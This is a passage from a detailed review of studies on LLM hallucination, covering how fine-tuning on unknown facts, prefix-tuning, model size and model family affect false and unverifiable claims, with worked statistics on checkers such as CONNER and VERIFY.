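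In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested this with PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model. They used short factual questions such as "Where is Paris located?" and first worked out which answers the model already knew. For each question, they wrote ten prompts, each with four randomly chosen example questions and answers, and collected one greedy answer and 16 sampled answers per prompt. They classed a fact as unknown if none of the 170 answers was correct, which was the case for about 36% of the facts.

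Gekhman and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size with different proportions of unknown facts, and tested it on questions that were not in the tuning data. The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. When they stopped training at the point of best performance on separate validation questions, after five to ten passes through the data, removing the unknown facts made almost no difference to test performance. After 50 passes, when the model had learned everything in the data, the unknown facts had made its test performance considerably worse.

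Accuracy dropped most when the training dataset contained only unknown facts. On the test questions, it fell from 37.5% at the early stopping point to 25.8% after 50 passes. On questions that the original model had always answered correctly under greedy decoding, accuracy fell from 95.6% to 55.8%.

Gekhman and colleagues summarised the pattern with a linear equation, which accounted for 86% of the variation in accuracy:

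Accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

K is the number of known facts the model has fitted during tuning, divided by the dataset size, and U is the same fraction for unknown facts. If half of the dataset is unknown facts, fitting all of them lowers the predicted accuracy by about 4.2 percentage points. Measured accuracy for such a dataset also fell by 4.2 points, from 43.0% at early stopping to 38.8% after 50 passes.

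Replacing the unknown answers with "I don't know" removed this drop. The model then answered 58.7% of the test questions at the early stopping point and 55.6% after 50 passes. In both cases, 61.8% of its answers were correct.

The same training data can contain more unknown facts for a small model than for a large one. In *Exploring the Knowledge Mismatch Hypothesis*, Wee and Baghdadi (2024) tuned one version of a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on the quiz answers it had already got right, with "I don't know" for the rest, and another version on answers from the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model. After one pass through the data, the version tuned on its own answers got 675 test questions wrong and 7,205 right, while the version tuned on the larger model's answers got 1,168 wrong and 8,390 right. Across five training lengths, tuning on the larger model's answers led to an average of 125% more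 wrong answers.

Some of that increase came from answering more often, because the larger model's data contained fewer examples of "I don't know". But the attempted answers also became less reliable. After one pass, 8.6% were wrong in the first version and 12.2% in the second.

These results make fine-tuning a poor explanation for the 2022 finding. DialoGPT-large was the smaller model, so it had probably learned fewer of the target facts before tuning, and tuning changed all its weights. If tuning on facts the models had not already learned had caused the difference, DialoGPT-large should have made more doubtful claims than the larger model. The effect may also have been small, because Li and colleagues stopped tuning after 15 validation checks in a row showed no improvement.

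### Does prefix-tuning have the same effect?

T5-XXL kept its original weights, which Li and colleagues mention as an advantage because it avoids the risk that a model forgets what it learned earlier. How much this protects the model depends on why unknown facts do harm. They might teach a model to answer without knowledge, a habit that a prefix could also teach. Or the new facts might overwrite old ones, which is harder when the weights are frozen.

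Gekhman and colleagues favoured the first explanation, partly because the harm spread to unrelated kinds of question. For instance, learning unknown locations made the model worse at naming the founders of organisations. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) found strong evidence for the second. They taught a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model up to a million invented facts about which country a place is in. Accuracy on real places fell by up to 39 percentage points when the invented places had realistic names, such as "Bergadena", but by no more than 4 when the names were random codes. The model had to answer without prior knowledge in both cases, so habit alone can't explain the difference.

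Kaplan and colleagues also repeated the original experiment with three models from the Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, using equal numbers of known and unknown facts. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, accuracy on known facts outside the tuning data peaked at 93% and then fell to 78%. It stayed near 96% when they left out the unknown facts. The 7- and 8-billion-parameter models ended 11 to 12 points below the accuracy they reached without unknown facts, so the larger models were, if anything, slightly less affected.

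The most relevant result for prefix-tuning comes from restricting which weights could change. When tuning updated only the attention layers, which pass information between tokens, the model learned 1% of the unknown facts and kept 93% accuracy on the known ones. With LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices alongside them, the model learned about 95% of the unknown facts, and its accuracy on the known ones fell to 83% at best. Accuracy on known facts therefore depends on how many new facts the model learns, and freezing the original weights is not enough by itself to preserve it.

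The prefix Li and colleagues used was only five positions long, and probably can't absorb many facts. In *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers*, Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2025) proved that, for a closely related method, the number of separate items a model can memorise grows at most in proportion to the length of the added text. Genewein, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, likewise conclude that prompting has limits that only changes to the weights can overcome. However, *Novel-WD* (2024), which tested how well models learn recent facts, reports that prefix-tuning did better than LoRA. A prefix can evidently store some facts, though the theory suggests that five positions would not hold thousands.

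Kaplan and colleagues did not test prefix-tuning, so this is an inference. T5-XXL probably lost less of its earlier knowledge than a fully fine-tuned model would have. It could still have learned from the examples to write a specific, encyclopedic sentence about any topic, including topics it knew nothing about.

### Unknown facts and longer answers

Most of these experiments used questions that could be answered in a few words, whereas the models in the 2022 study wrote whole sentences. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) similarly criticizes earlier work for relying mainly on short questions and mixing different kinds of knowledge in the training data.

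Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, ran a comparable test with longer text. They took example conversations written by volunteers and split each reply into individual claims. They asked Qwen3 4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, several questions about each claim to find out which claims were already part of its knowledge. They then tuned the model on three versions of the data that differed in the share of such claims, and had it describe 500 varied subjects and write biographies of 500 people.

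| Known share of factual claims in tuning data | Supported claims, varied subjects | Supported claims, biographies | Biographies refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 84.7% | 51.8% | 214 |
| 50% | 78.7% | 39.5% | 13 |
| 0% | 79.0% | 39.1% | 4 |

Tuning on known claims alone gave the most accurate text. Going from half unknown claims to all unknown claims made hardly any difference, which does not fit the linear relationship for short answers. Refusals explain part of the gain. All three versions of the tuning data contained the same number of example refusals, but the model tuned only on known claims declined to write 214 of the 500 biographies. It had probably learned to avoid people it knew little about, which raises the share of supported claims in the biographies it did write. The 100% version also had more claims per reply than the 0% version (16.5 versus 12.6), a difference that Becker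 and colleagues acknowledge they did not control.

These percentages exclude every claim that the automatic fact-checker could not settle. They show that unknown facts in tuning data lead to more false claims in longer text, but not whether such facts also lead to more of the hard-to-verify claims that Li and colleagues noticed in T5-XXL.

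## Later checks of generated knowledge with larger models

Li and colleagues could not separate the effect of size from chance or from differences between model families. Three studies from 2022 and 2023 gave larger models much the same task, and two later ones compared sizes within families on scientific topics. Developers replaced most of these models years ago, including FLAN-T5, the first LLaMA models and GPT-3.5, so their error rates are not a sound basis for judging current systems. The rates are still relevant here because the 2022 remark concerned models of roughly that generation.

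### Correctness from 126 million to 530 billion parameters

Liu and colleagues also had models write knowledge for conversations from Wizard of Wikipedia. They used four GPT-style models, with 126 million, 357 million, 1.3 billion and 530 billion parameters. A program searched the training conversations for the ten most similar to the current one and put them in the prompt, each with its topic and its sentence of knowledge. The model then wrote a new sentence of knowledge, following these examples. Liu and colleagues tuned none of the models and used greedy decoding for all four. Tuning and decoding were therefore the same at every size, whereas both differed between DialoGPT-large and T5-XXL.

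Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, rated 90 sentences per model on each test set. A sentence received 4 points if entirely correct, 3 if at least half correct, 2 if less than half correct and 1 if completely incorrect. The third test set, Wizard of Internet, has conversations that draw on the whole web, and only about 6% of its topics appeared in the collection that supplied the examples.

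| Parameters | Wizard of Wikipedia, seen topics | Wizard of Wikipedia, unseen topics | Wizard of Internet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 126 million | 3.71 | 3.19 | 2.93 |
| 357 million | 3.80 | 3.56 | 3.29 |
| 1.3 billion | 3.90 | 3.72 | 3.51 |
| 530 billion | 3.96 | 3.94 | 3.84 |

Correctness rose with each increase in model size, and the largest model beat the smallest by a statistically significant margin on all three sets. The gains were smallest on seen topics, where even a small model could use facts from the examples in its prompt.

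These averages also limit how many sentences could have contained an error. Any rating below "all correct" is one to three points short of the maximum of 4. On unseen topics, the 530-billion-parameter model averaged 0.06 points below the maximum, so between 2% and 6% of its ratings were below "all correct". The smallest model averaged 0.81 points below the maximum, so between 27% and 81% of its ratings were below "all correct". The two ranges do not overlap, so flawed sentences were much rarer with the larger model, however the ratings were distributed.

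The workers could not mark a claim as unverifiable. They saw a few related and correct sentences next to each claim they rated, but these can't cover everything a model might write. In one conversation, someone asks about the long-term risks of inhaling helium. The 357-million-parameter model listed shortness of breath, and the 1.3-billion-parameter model added chest tightness and coughing. A worker whose references did not mention coughing had to search or guess. Li and colleagues' annotators could have chosen NEI, but these workers had to give the claim a score from 1 to 4. If they gave plausible claims the benefit of the doubt, the larger models' ratings may be inflated.

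A second test makes this less worrying. Workers compared full replies from two models and chose the one with more correct information, with instructions to check facts online when unsure. On unseen topics, they preferred the 530-billion-parameter model in 50.0% of cases and the 1.3-billion-parameter model in 38.9%, and called the rest a tie. A reply could also win by listing more facts, so the comparison does not measure accuracy alone. Overall, Liu and colleagues provide good evidence that false claims became rarer as models got larger on this task, but no evidence about unresolved claims.

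### An automatic score with a "non-verified" share

Chen, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Factuality*, measured unresolved claims with an automatic system called CONNER. They tested three models: Google's FLAN-T5, a version of T5 tuned to follow instructions (11 billion parameters); Meta's LLaMA (65 billion); and OpenAI's text-davinci-003, which they call ChatGPT. Each model wrote knowledge for 500 conversations from Wizard of Wikipedia and 500 questions from Natural Questions.

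CONNER scores a piece of generated knowledge as follows:

1. It splits the text into sentences and retrieves several pieces of evidence for each one.
2. An entailment model, which judges whether one text follows from another, compares the sentence with each piece of evidence. It gives three probabilities: that the evidence confirms the sentence, that it does neither, and that it contradicts it.
3. For each sentence, CONNER keeps the result from the most favourable piece of evidence.
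4. The sentence with the weakest confirmation sets the score for the whole text.

In symbols, with sentences sᵢ and pieces of evidence eᵢⱼ:

Score = minᵢ maxⱼ NLI(sᵢ, eᵢⱼ)

NLI stands for natural language inference, the task that the entailment model performs. In this invented example, the text has three sentences:

| | Confirmed | Neither | Contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence 1 | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
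| Sentence 2 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Sentence 3 | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.02 |

The whole text takes the values of sentence 2, so it counts as 30% consistent, 60% non-verified and 10% inconsistent. One obscure sentence is enough to produce a high non-verified share, and a longer text is more likely to contain one. When Chen and colleagues added worked examples to the prompt, the models generally wrote longer texts, and the same LLaMA model's non-verified share on Wizard of Wikipedia rose from 8.89% to 12.05%.

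Step 3 probably also moves some false claims into the non-verified group. Suppose one page contradicts a sentence and another is irrelevant to it. The irrelevant page will often get a slightly higher probability of confirming the sentence, so CONNER keeps that page and records the sentence as non-verified.

These are the results for Wizard of Wikipedia without examples in the prompt:

| Source of the text | Consistent | Non-verified | Inconsistent |
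|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN-T5, 11 billion | 77.90% | 17.28% | 4.82% |
| LLaMA, 65 billion | 89.46% | 8.89% | 1.65% |
| text-davinci-003 | 88.51% | 10.38% | 1.11% |
| DPR | 91.96% | 5.18% | 2.87% |

The two larger models' non-verified shares were little more than half of FLAN-T5's. DPR, in the last row, is a useful baseline because it is a retrieval program that copies its passages from Wikipedia. CONNER still failed to verify 5.18% of that text and classified 2.87% as inconsistent with the evidence. Much of LLaMA's 8.89% could therefore be due to checking errors.

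Three annotators rated 400 texts to test the score. They gave a text 2 points if every sentence was verified, 1 if at least one was not verified but none was wrong, and 0 if at least one was wrong. Chen and colleagues measured how well the score matched these ratings with Somers' D. Among pairs of texts with different ratings, this is the share that CONNER ranks correctly minus the share it ranks in the wrong order. It was between 0.63 and 0.66 for the three language models on Natural Questions. A value of 0.66 means that CONNER ranks about 83% of such pairs correctly, leaving ties aside. This is a good result for the score as a whole, but it does not show that CONNER and the annotators would call the same sentences non-verified.

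### What human annotators could not settle

Guan, Dodge and colleagues had people make these judgements in *Language Models Hallucinate, but May Excel at Fact Verification* (2023). They tested FLAN-T5 with 11 billion parameters, LLaMA with 30 and 65 billion, and text-davinci-003, which they call GPT-3.5. In one task, the model was given the first two tokens of a claim in FEVER and completed the sentence. In the other, it wrote five sentences about a subject that has a Wikipedia article.

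Three workers searched Wikipedia for evidence on each sentence, and the majority decided the label. Guan and colleagues removed a sentence if even one worker called it subjective or hard to understand, so "no evidence" here means a checkable claim that the workers could neither confirm nor refute. Agreement between workers (Fleiss' kappa) was 0.91 for the completed sentences and 0.74 for the paragraphs.

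| Task and model | Sentences | Factual | False | No evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completion, FLAN-T5 11B | 48 | 33.3% | 50.0% | 16.7% |
| Completion, LLaMA 30B | 49 | 75.5% | 14.3% | 10.2% |
| Completion, LLaMA 65B | 47 | 68.1% | 19.2% | 12.8% |
| Completion, GPT-3.5 | 49 | 89.8% | 6.1% | 4.1% |
| Paragraph, FLAN-T5 11B | 147 | 10.2% | 58.5% | 31.3% |
| Paragraph, LLaMA 30B | 143 | 29.4% | 41.3% | 29.4% |
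| Paragraph, LLaMA 65B | 139 | 33.1% | 36.0% | 30.9% |
| Paragraph, GPT-3.5 | 139 | 37.4% | 37.4% | 25.2% |

In the paragraphs, the factual share more than tripled from FLAN-T5 to GPT-3.5, while the unresolved share stayed between a quarter and a third. The two LLaMA models are the only pair from one family. The larger one did slightly better on paragraphs but worse on completions, where it wrote fewer factual sentences and more false and unresolved ones.

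Samples this small can't support much of a conclusion about the LLaMA pair. The 95% margin of error for a difference between two shares is approximately:

Margin = 1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂]

The larger LLaMA model's factual share of completions was 7.4 percentage points lower than the smaller model's, with a margin of error of 18 points, so the true difference could be anywhere from 25 points lower to 11 points higher. Six of the larger model's completions were unresolved, compared with five of the smaller model's. In the paragraphs, the larger model's unresolved share was 1.6 points higher, with a margin of about 11 points. The true margins for paragraphs are wider because sentences about the same subject tend to be right or wrong together.

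FLAN-T5 and GPT-3.5 differed much more clearly in factual sentences, by 27 points with a margin of 9. But even these two did not differ reliably in the unresolved share of their paragraphs (6 points, with a margin of 10).

The larger models look worse when unresolved sentences are measured as a share of the paragraph sentences that were not factual. That share was 35% for FLAN-T5, 42% for the smaller LLaMA model and 46% for the larger one. It rose because false sentences became rarer while the number of unresolved ones hardly changed, so the increase does not show that larger models were more prone to unverifiable claims.

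The unresolved share depended more on the task than on the model, ranging from 4% to 17% for completions and from 25% to 31% for paragraphs. Guan and colleagues suggest that the models knew less about the subjects of the paragraphs, because the openings of the completions occurred about 335 times as often as those subjects in a large collection of web text. Workers may also find less on Wikipedia about a rare subject. Chen and colleagues similarly found that LLaMA was less reliable on Wizard of Wikipedia topics whose articles had few readers.

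### Sizes within one family

Chen and colleagues also compared three sizes of LLaMA and three of FLAN-T5 on Natural Questions, again without examples in the prompt. "Consistent" is CONNER's factuality score. "Valid answers" is how often a second model answered correctly after reading the generated knowledge.

| Model | Parameters | Consistent | Valid answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 7 billion | 77.3% | 37.5% |
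| LLaMA | 33 billion | 65.6% | 40.2% |
| LLaMA | 65 billion | 94.2% | 42.0% |
| FLAN-T5 | 780 million | 50.6% | 25.2% |
| FLAN-T5 | 3 billion | 65.7% | 32.4% |
| FLAN-T5 | 11 billion | 58.4% | 32.5% |

The largest LLaMA model was the most factual of the three, but the middle one, with 33 billion parameters, did worse than the smallest. In FLAN-T5, the middle model did best. With 500 questions per model, LLaMA's drop of 11.7 points from the smallest model to the middle one is about four times its standard error, so the choice of questions probably doesn't explain it. The prompt is a more likely explanation, because Chen and colleagues describe prompting without examples as highly unstable, and a wording that works well for one model size may work badly for another. The figures don't separate non-verified text from inconsistent text, so we can't tell whether the 33-billion-parameter model invented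 more or only wrote more that CONNER could not confirm.

The answers improved with model size in both families, although factuality was uneven. Larger models evidently supplied the required fact more often, even when other parts of their text were less reliable.

*DAHL* (Seo, Lim and colleagues, 2024), a larger experiment, found a steadier pattern. It asked models 8,573 questions based on biomedical research papers. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, split each response into pieces of information, and a second model with access to web documents judged each piece true or false. The DAHL score is the average share judged true. All the open models were pre-trained versions without later tuning, so the different sizes did not also differ in tuning, as they usually do.

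| Family | Parameters | DAHL score | Judged false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2 | 0.5 billion | 0.761 | 23.9% |
| Qwen-2 | 1.5 billion | 0.815 | 18.5% |
| Qwen-2 | 7 billion | 0.887 | 11.3% |
| Qwen-2 | 72 billion | 0.900 | 10.0% |
| Gemma-2 | 2 billion | 0.840 | 16.0% |
| Gemma-2 | 9 billion | 0.877 | 12.4% |
| Llama-3.1 | 8 billion | 0.863 | 13.7% |
| Llama-3.1 | 70 billion | 0.873 | 12.7% |

Within each family, larger models scored higher than smaller ones, but the gains were small above 7 to 8 billion parameters. The share of false information in Qwen-2's responses fell by more than half from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, while a further tenfold increase in size lowered it by only 1.3 percentage points. Model family mattered more than that tenfold increase, since Qwen-2 with 7 billion parameters scored higher than Llama-3.1 with 70 billion.

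Errors by the checker could cause some of this flattening. If the checker rejects a fixed share of true statements, even a perfect model scores below 1, and scores bunch together near that limit. But GPT-4o reached 0.937 under the same checker, so the larger open models still had room to improve. The experiment didn't measure unresolved claims, because the checker had to label every statement true or false.

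### Was it the T5 family?

The T5-XXL model in the 2022 comparison and FLAN-T5 11B have the same architecture and number of parameters. FLAN-T5 had the highest unresolved share in all four tests that included it, LLaMA 65B and text-davinci-003:

| Study | Test | FLAN-T5 11B | LLaMA 65B | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Wizard of Wikipedia | 17.3% | 8.9% | 10.4% |
| Chen and colleagues | Natural Questions | 27.8% | 4.8% | 13.6% |
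| Guan and colleagues | Completions | 16.7% | 12.8% | 4.1% |
| Guan and colleagues | Paragraphs | 31.3% | 30.9% | 25.2% |

T5-XXL may therefore have written more hard-to-verify claims than DialoGPT-large because of something about T5 rather than because it was larger. But FLAN-T5 is also the smallest model in this table, so the same figures would appear if unresolved claims became rarer as models got larger.

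Comparing LLaMA 7B with the larger FLAN-T5 11B helps separate these two explanations. CONNER found that 77.3% of LLaMA's text on Natural Questions was consistent with the evidence. At most 22.7% was therefore non-verified, less than FLAN-T5's 27.8%, so model family mattered more than size in this case.

Two FLAN-T5 models, with 780 million and 11 billion parameters, are close in size to the two models of 2022. The consistent share of the text was 50.6% for the smaller FLAN-T5 model and 58.4% for the larger. If size alone made T5 models write more doubtful claims, this share should have fallen. It did fall between the models with 3 billion and 11 billion parameters, so the evidence from within the family is mixed.

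There are two main objections to the family explanation. First, Google tuned FLAN-T5 on more than 1,800 tasks, while Li and colleagues prefix-tuned T5-XXL on a single dataset. If instruction tuning made FLAN-T5 hallucinate more, its poor results would not carry over to T5-XXL. Second, these studies compared FLAN-T5 with much stronger models and did not include DialoGPT. A T5 model could do worse than LLaMA but still better than a small dialogue model.

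The family explanation is plausible, and at least as well supported as the explanation by size.

### Assertive wording and invented citations

Larger models might also word their claims more strongly, which would make the claims harder to verify. For example, "this treatment often helps" is easier to support than "this treatment cures the disease". In *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?*, Abu Ahmad, Rauscher and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly newer models word their claims. They asked 18 models for a 200-word paragraph on each of 2,500 scientific concepts, followed by a list of references. The models include seven pairs of a smaller and a larger model, some general and some with extra tuning on scientific text.

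Three of their automatic measures are relevant here. OpenFActScore splits a paragraph into claims and calculates how many are supported by a survey or encyclopedia article on the concept, with a penalty for short responses. A second program rates each sentence from 1 to 6 for how certain its wording is. The third, CiteVal, checks whether the references exist by looking them up in a register of scholarly publications.

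The table gives the effect of model size as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. Researchers usually call 0.2 a small effect and 0.8 a large one. A positive value means the larger model scored higher.

| Pair | Supported claims | Certainty of wording | Existing references |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7B and 70B | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| Tulu 2, 7B and 70B | 0.13 | 0.15 | 1.06 |
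| SciTulu, 7B and 70B | 0.10 | −0.11 | 1.04 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B and 14B | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| SciLitLLM, 7B and 14B | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| Qwen3, 8B and 32B | −0.05 | −0.12 | 0.36 |
| S1-Base, 8B and 32B | 0.01 | −0.51 | 0.28 |

Abu Ahmad and colleagues report an effect of 0.34 for Llama 2's supported claims, but their average scores, 0.614 and 0.622, give an effect of about 0.04.

The larger model's wording was more certain in four pairs and less certain in three, and the strongest effect was a decrease. Most of the changes were too small for a reader to notice. In Qwen2.5, for example, the typical certainty rating rose from 4.844 to 4.859. These results suggest that assertive wording does not generally explain hard-to-verify claims in larger models, though it could still explain them in a particular pair, such as DialoGPT-large and T5-XXL.

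The effects of size on supported claims were also tiny. The larger model did significantly better in three pairs and significantly worse in the Qwen3 pair, with no reliable difference in the other three. Tuning had more influence than size. Across all the open models, tuning on scientific text was associated with fewer supported claims (d = 0.15) and more certain wording (d = 0.15), while supported claims differed by only d = 0.04 between models above and below 8 billion parameters.

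The measure of supported claims is weak, though. Annotators with degrees in the relevant fields checked 958 claims, and their judgements agreed with OpenFActScore barely more than chance would predict (κ = 0.05). The annotators agreed only modestly with each other about which claims were supported (κ = 0.30). The claims all came from GPT-4o-mini and Perplexity's Sonar, so the annotators did not compare smaller and larger models of the same family.

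A checker this unreliable can miss a real improvement. For example, if it accepts 65% of true claims and 60% of false ones, its kappa would be about 0.05. If a larger model then produced ten more true claims and ten fewer false ones per hundred, the expected number of accepted claims would rise by only 10 × (0.65 − 0.60) = 0.5. The larger models may therefore have been more accurate despite the near-zero effects.

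Abu Ahmad and colleagues also used VeriScore, which checks claims through web searches and agreed better with the annotators (κ = 0.27). The larger models scored higher on it, with an effect of 0.28. But the team ran it on only some of the models. The larger ones were the 70-billion-parameter versions of Tulu 2 and SciTulu, and the smaller ones came from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 families. As in the 2022 comparison, the effect of size therefore can't be separated from the effect of model family.

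References are easier to judge because one can check whether a publication exists. CiteVal matched a manual check for 90% of 115 references. The larger model did better in all seven pairs, but the two largest effects, for Tulu 2 and SciTulu, are partly misleading. The 7-billion-parameter versions of these models often just repeated the two sample references from the prompt, which counted as giving none. In the other five pairs, the effects were between 0.21 and 0.36, a small but consistent improvement with size.

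## Llama 3.1 at 405 and 70 billion parameters: more claims that could not be decided

The closest later parallel to the 2022 finding comes from two models in the same family. In *FactBench*, Fatahi Bayat, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested seven models, including Meta's Llama 3.1 with 70 and with 405 billion parameters, on 1,000 requests that people had typed into chatbots. The larger Llama model made fewer claims that the evidence contradicted, but more that an automatic checker could not decide. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues attribute the extra undecided claims mainly to more subjective wording.

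### How the checker labels an answer

The checker, called VERIFY, runs on an earlier Meta model, Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters. One of its examples is an answer comparing two graphics cards, the RTX 3060 and the RTX 3060 Ti. VERIFY processes such an answer in five steps:

1. It splits the answer into short units and labels each one by type, such as fact, claim, instruction, question or disclaimer. "The RTX 3060 has a memory bandwidth of 360 GB/s" is a fact. "The difference is relatively small" is a claim, a label for statements that may be subjective or depend on context.
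2. It keeps the facts and claims and drops everything else, such as the advice to consider power consumption.
3. It rewrites each unit so that it makes sense alone. "The difference" becomes "the difference in memory bandwidth between the RTX 3060 Ti and RTX 3060".
4. It writes a Google query, reads the snippets that come back and writes a better query, for five rounds.
5. It labels the unit *supported* if the evidence backs it, *unsupported* if the evidence contradicts it, and *undecidable* if the evidence is insufficient.

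"Unsupported" therefore means roughly what "refuted" meant in the 2022 study, and "undecidable" is close to NEI. But VERIFY also checks opinions. Its instructions use the statement that a company is "reputable" as an example of a claim, so VERIFY searches for evidence of it.

### Results for the two sizes

The prompts fall into three tiers according to the strength of the model that the user had originally been talking to. Hard prompts come from conversations with strong models of the time, such as GPT-4. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues also scored the answers with three older checkers. FactScore compares very small facts with Wikipedia, SAFE uses Google, and FactCheck-GPT uses Google but falls back on its own model's memory when it finds no evidence. The table gives factual precision in percent:

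| Checker | Hard, 70B | Hard, 405B | Moderate, 70B | Moderate, 405B | Easy, 70B | Easy, 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VERIFY | 70.07 | 68.59 | 75.76 | 75.05 | 89.30 | 86.57 |
| SAFE | 65.82 | 64.81 | 68.74 | 67.82 | 80.01 | 78.87 |
| FactScore | 57.27 | 56.81 | 58.44 | 57.92 | 73.05 | 73.34 |
| FactCheck-GPT | 82.82 | 83.77 | 86.38 | 86.60 | 94.08 | 93.66 |

The larger model scored lower in nine of the twelve comparisons, including all three with VERIFY. Two of the three exceptions come from FactCheck-GPT, the only checker that can accept a claim without outside evidence. Which model scores higher therefore depends partly on what a checker does when its search fails.

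Fatahi Bayat and colleagues broke down the labels for the two Llama models, GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. The 405-billion-parameter model had the highest undecidable share of the four. The shares of the three labels add up to 100%, so if the larger Llama model had a lower unsupported share than the smaller one in every tier, its undecidable share must have been higher by more than the gap in precision. The difference would be at least 1.5 percentage points on hard prompts, 0.7 on moderate ones and 2.7 on easy ones.

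These differences are small. Averaged over all 1,000 prompts, the gap in VERIFY's precision is 1.4 points. If precision varies from answer to answer with a standard deviation of 20 points, about what Abu Ahmad and colleagues found for a similar score, the standard error of the gap is 20 × √(2/1000), or 0.9 points, so the gap could be due to chance. Both models answered the same prompts, which probably makes the true standard error smaller, so the difference may well be real, but it is not certain.

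Model family again mattered more than size. Mistral Large 2, with 123 billion parameters, beat both Llama models in every tier and reached 75.19% on hard prompts.

### The explanation from subjective wording

To find the cause, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues read the 30 cases with the largest gap in precision between the two Llama models. They noticed that the larger model used more subjective modifiers, such as "solid", "exclusive" and "well-known", while the smaller one usually used plain descriptions.

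In one case, both models recommended the same guide to the Debian operating system. The smaller model called it a guidebook of Debian basics, which VERIFY marked as supported. The larger model called it "a solid foundation for understanding Debian's basics". VERIFY found a source that praised the book as a nice way to get started but criticised its lack of depth, and marked the unit as undecidable.

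The larger model's sentence contains the same fact as the smaller model's, plus a judgement. A checker can confirm that the book covers the basics, but there is no agreed standard for calling a book "solid", and reviewers may disagree. Because VERIFY gives the unit a single label, the model gets no credit for the fact when the judgement can't be settled. The same problem arises with the graphics cards. Sources confirm bandwidths of 360 and 448 GB/s, but whether a 24% advantage is "relatively small" is still a matter of judgement.

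A separate program for detecting subjective language classified 9.4% of the larger model's units as subjective, compared with 7.5% of the smaller model's. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues conclude that this explains the larger model's higher share of undecidable units, but it probably explains only part of it. If every subjective unit were undecidable and every other unit decidable, the difference in subjective units would add only 1.9 points to the undecidable share. VERIFY presumably labels some subjective units as supported, which would make the contribution smaller. The actual gap between the models' undecidable shares was at least 1.4 points.

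The 30 cases also represent typical answers poorly, because the team picked them for their extreme gaps. A more direct test would be to delete the subjective words from the larger model's answers and run the checker again.

Some undecidable units contain no subjective words at all. Asked for ways to test prompts on several language models, the 405-billion-parameter model described "LLaMA (Large Language Model Application)" as an open-source framework for that purpose. No such framework exists under that name, since LLaMA is Meta's own model family. VERIFY labelled one resulting unit, that LLaMA supports multiple input formats, as undecidable. The wording is plain, and the trouble is that the model had invented the thing it was describing. (FactCheck-GPT marked the same unit as supported, along with the false statement that LLaMA supports models from Google and Microsoft, so its higher scores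 for the larger model deserve some suspicion.)

Even if wording explains most of the difference, the wording may vary because Meta tuned the two models differently, not because one is larger.

### How undecidable claims affect the score

Besides precision, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues report a hallucination score, in which an undecidable unit counts half as much as an unsupported one:

H = (unsupported + 0.5 × undecidable) / √(verifiable units)

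The verifiable units are all the facts and claims that VERIFY kept. Here are two invented answers with 25 such units each:

| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | 17 | 22 |
| Unsupported | 2 | 2 |
| Undecidable | 6 | 1 |
| Factual precision | 17/25 = 68% | 22/25 = 88% |
| Hallucination score | (2 + 3) / 5 = 1.0 | (2 + 0.5) / 5 = 0.5 |

Answer A has twice the hallucination score of answer B, although the evidence contradicts two units in each. If A's extra undecidable units are true statements with an added adjective, the two answers contain the same number of false statements.

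Because of the square root, a model that writes longer answers also gets a worse score at the same precision. An answer four times as long as A, with the same proportions, would score (8 + 12) / 10 = 2.0.

The two Llama models scored very close to each other on this measure. The 405B model did worse than the 70B model on hard prompts (0.93 against 0.89) and easy ones (0.40 against 0.33), and slightly better on moderate ones (0.70 against 0.71).

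The weight of 0.5 comes from a manual check of 570 undecidable units from 25 answers by each of four models. Two annotators judged 57% of the units factual. The share was 68.4% for GPT-4o, 52% for Llama 3.1 70B and 51% for Llama 3.1 405B. Undecidable claims from the two Llama models were therefore about equally likely to be true, though the sample was too small to rule out a difference of ten points.

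If about half of the extra undecidable claims are true, based on this check, the 1.5-point gap in precision on hard prompts shrinks to about 0.7 points. It shrinks further, and could reverse, to the extent that the larger model made fewer unsupported claims. But annotators accepted only about half of the undecidable claims as factual, which is evidence against treating them as a harmless matter of style.

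### How reliable are the labels?

Fatahi Bayat and colleagues had two annotators label each of 4,467 units from 160 answers as "factual" or "other". The annotators agreed on 85.9% of the units. Cohen's kappa was only 0.57, because most units were factual and chance alone would have produced about 67% agreement. Across answers, VERIFY's labels correlated with the human ones at 0.97 for factual units and 0.73 for the others. None of the three older checkers had a higher correlation for either label.

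The category "other" includes both refuted claims and claims the annotators could not settle. The human labels therefore support VERIFY's measure of precision, but they do not show that it distinguishes unsupported claims from undecidable ones. As with NEI labels, some of the larger model's undecidable claims could be false if evidence was missed, and its lower share of unsupported claims would then be misleading.

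Fatahi Bayat and colleagues report in the final version of the paper that, when splitting the answers, VERIFY captured 86.9% of the factual content that people identified in the larger Llama model's answers, but only 80.4% for the smaller one. If the content it missed was harder to verify than average, the smaller model's precision is too high. The test used only 12 answers per model, so the difference is uncertain. The choice of judge could also matter, because a 70-billion-parameter model may struggle to connect evidence with more complicated statements. Nobody reran the comparison with a stronger judge.

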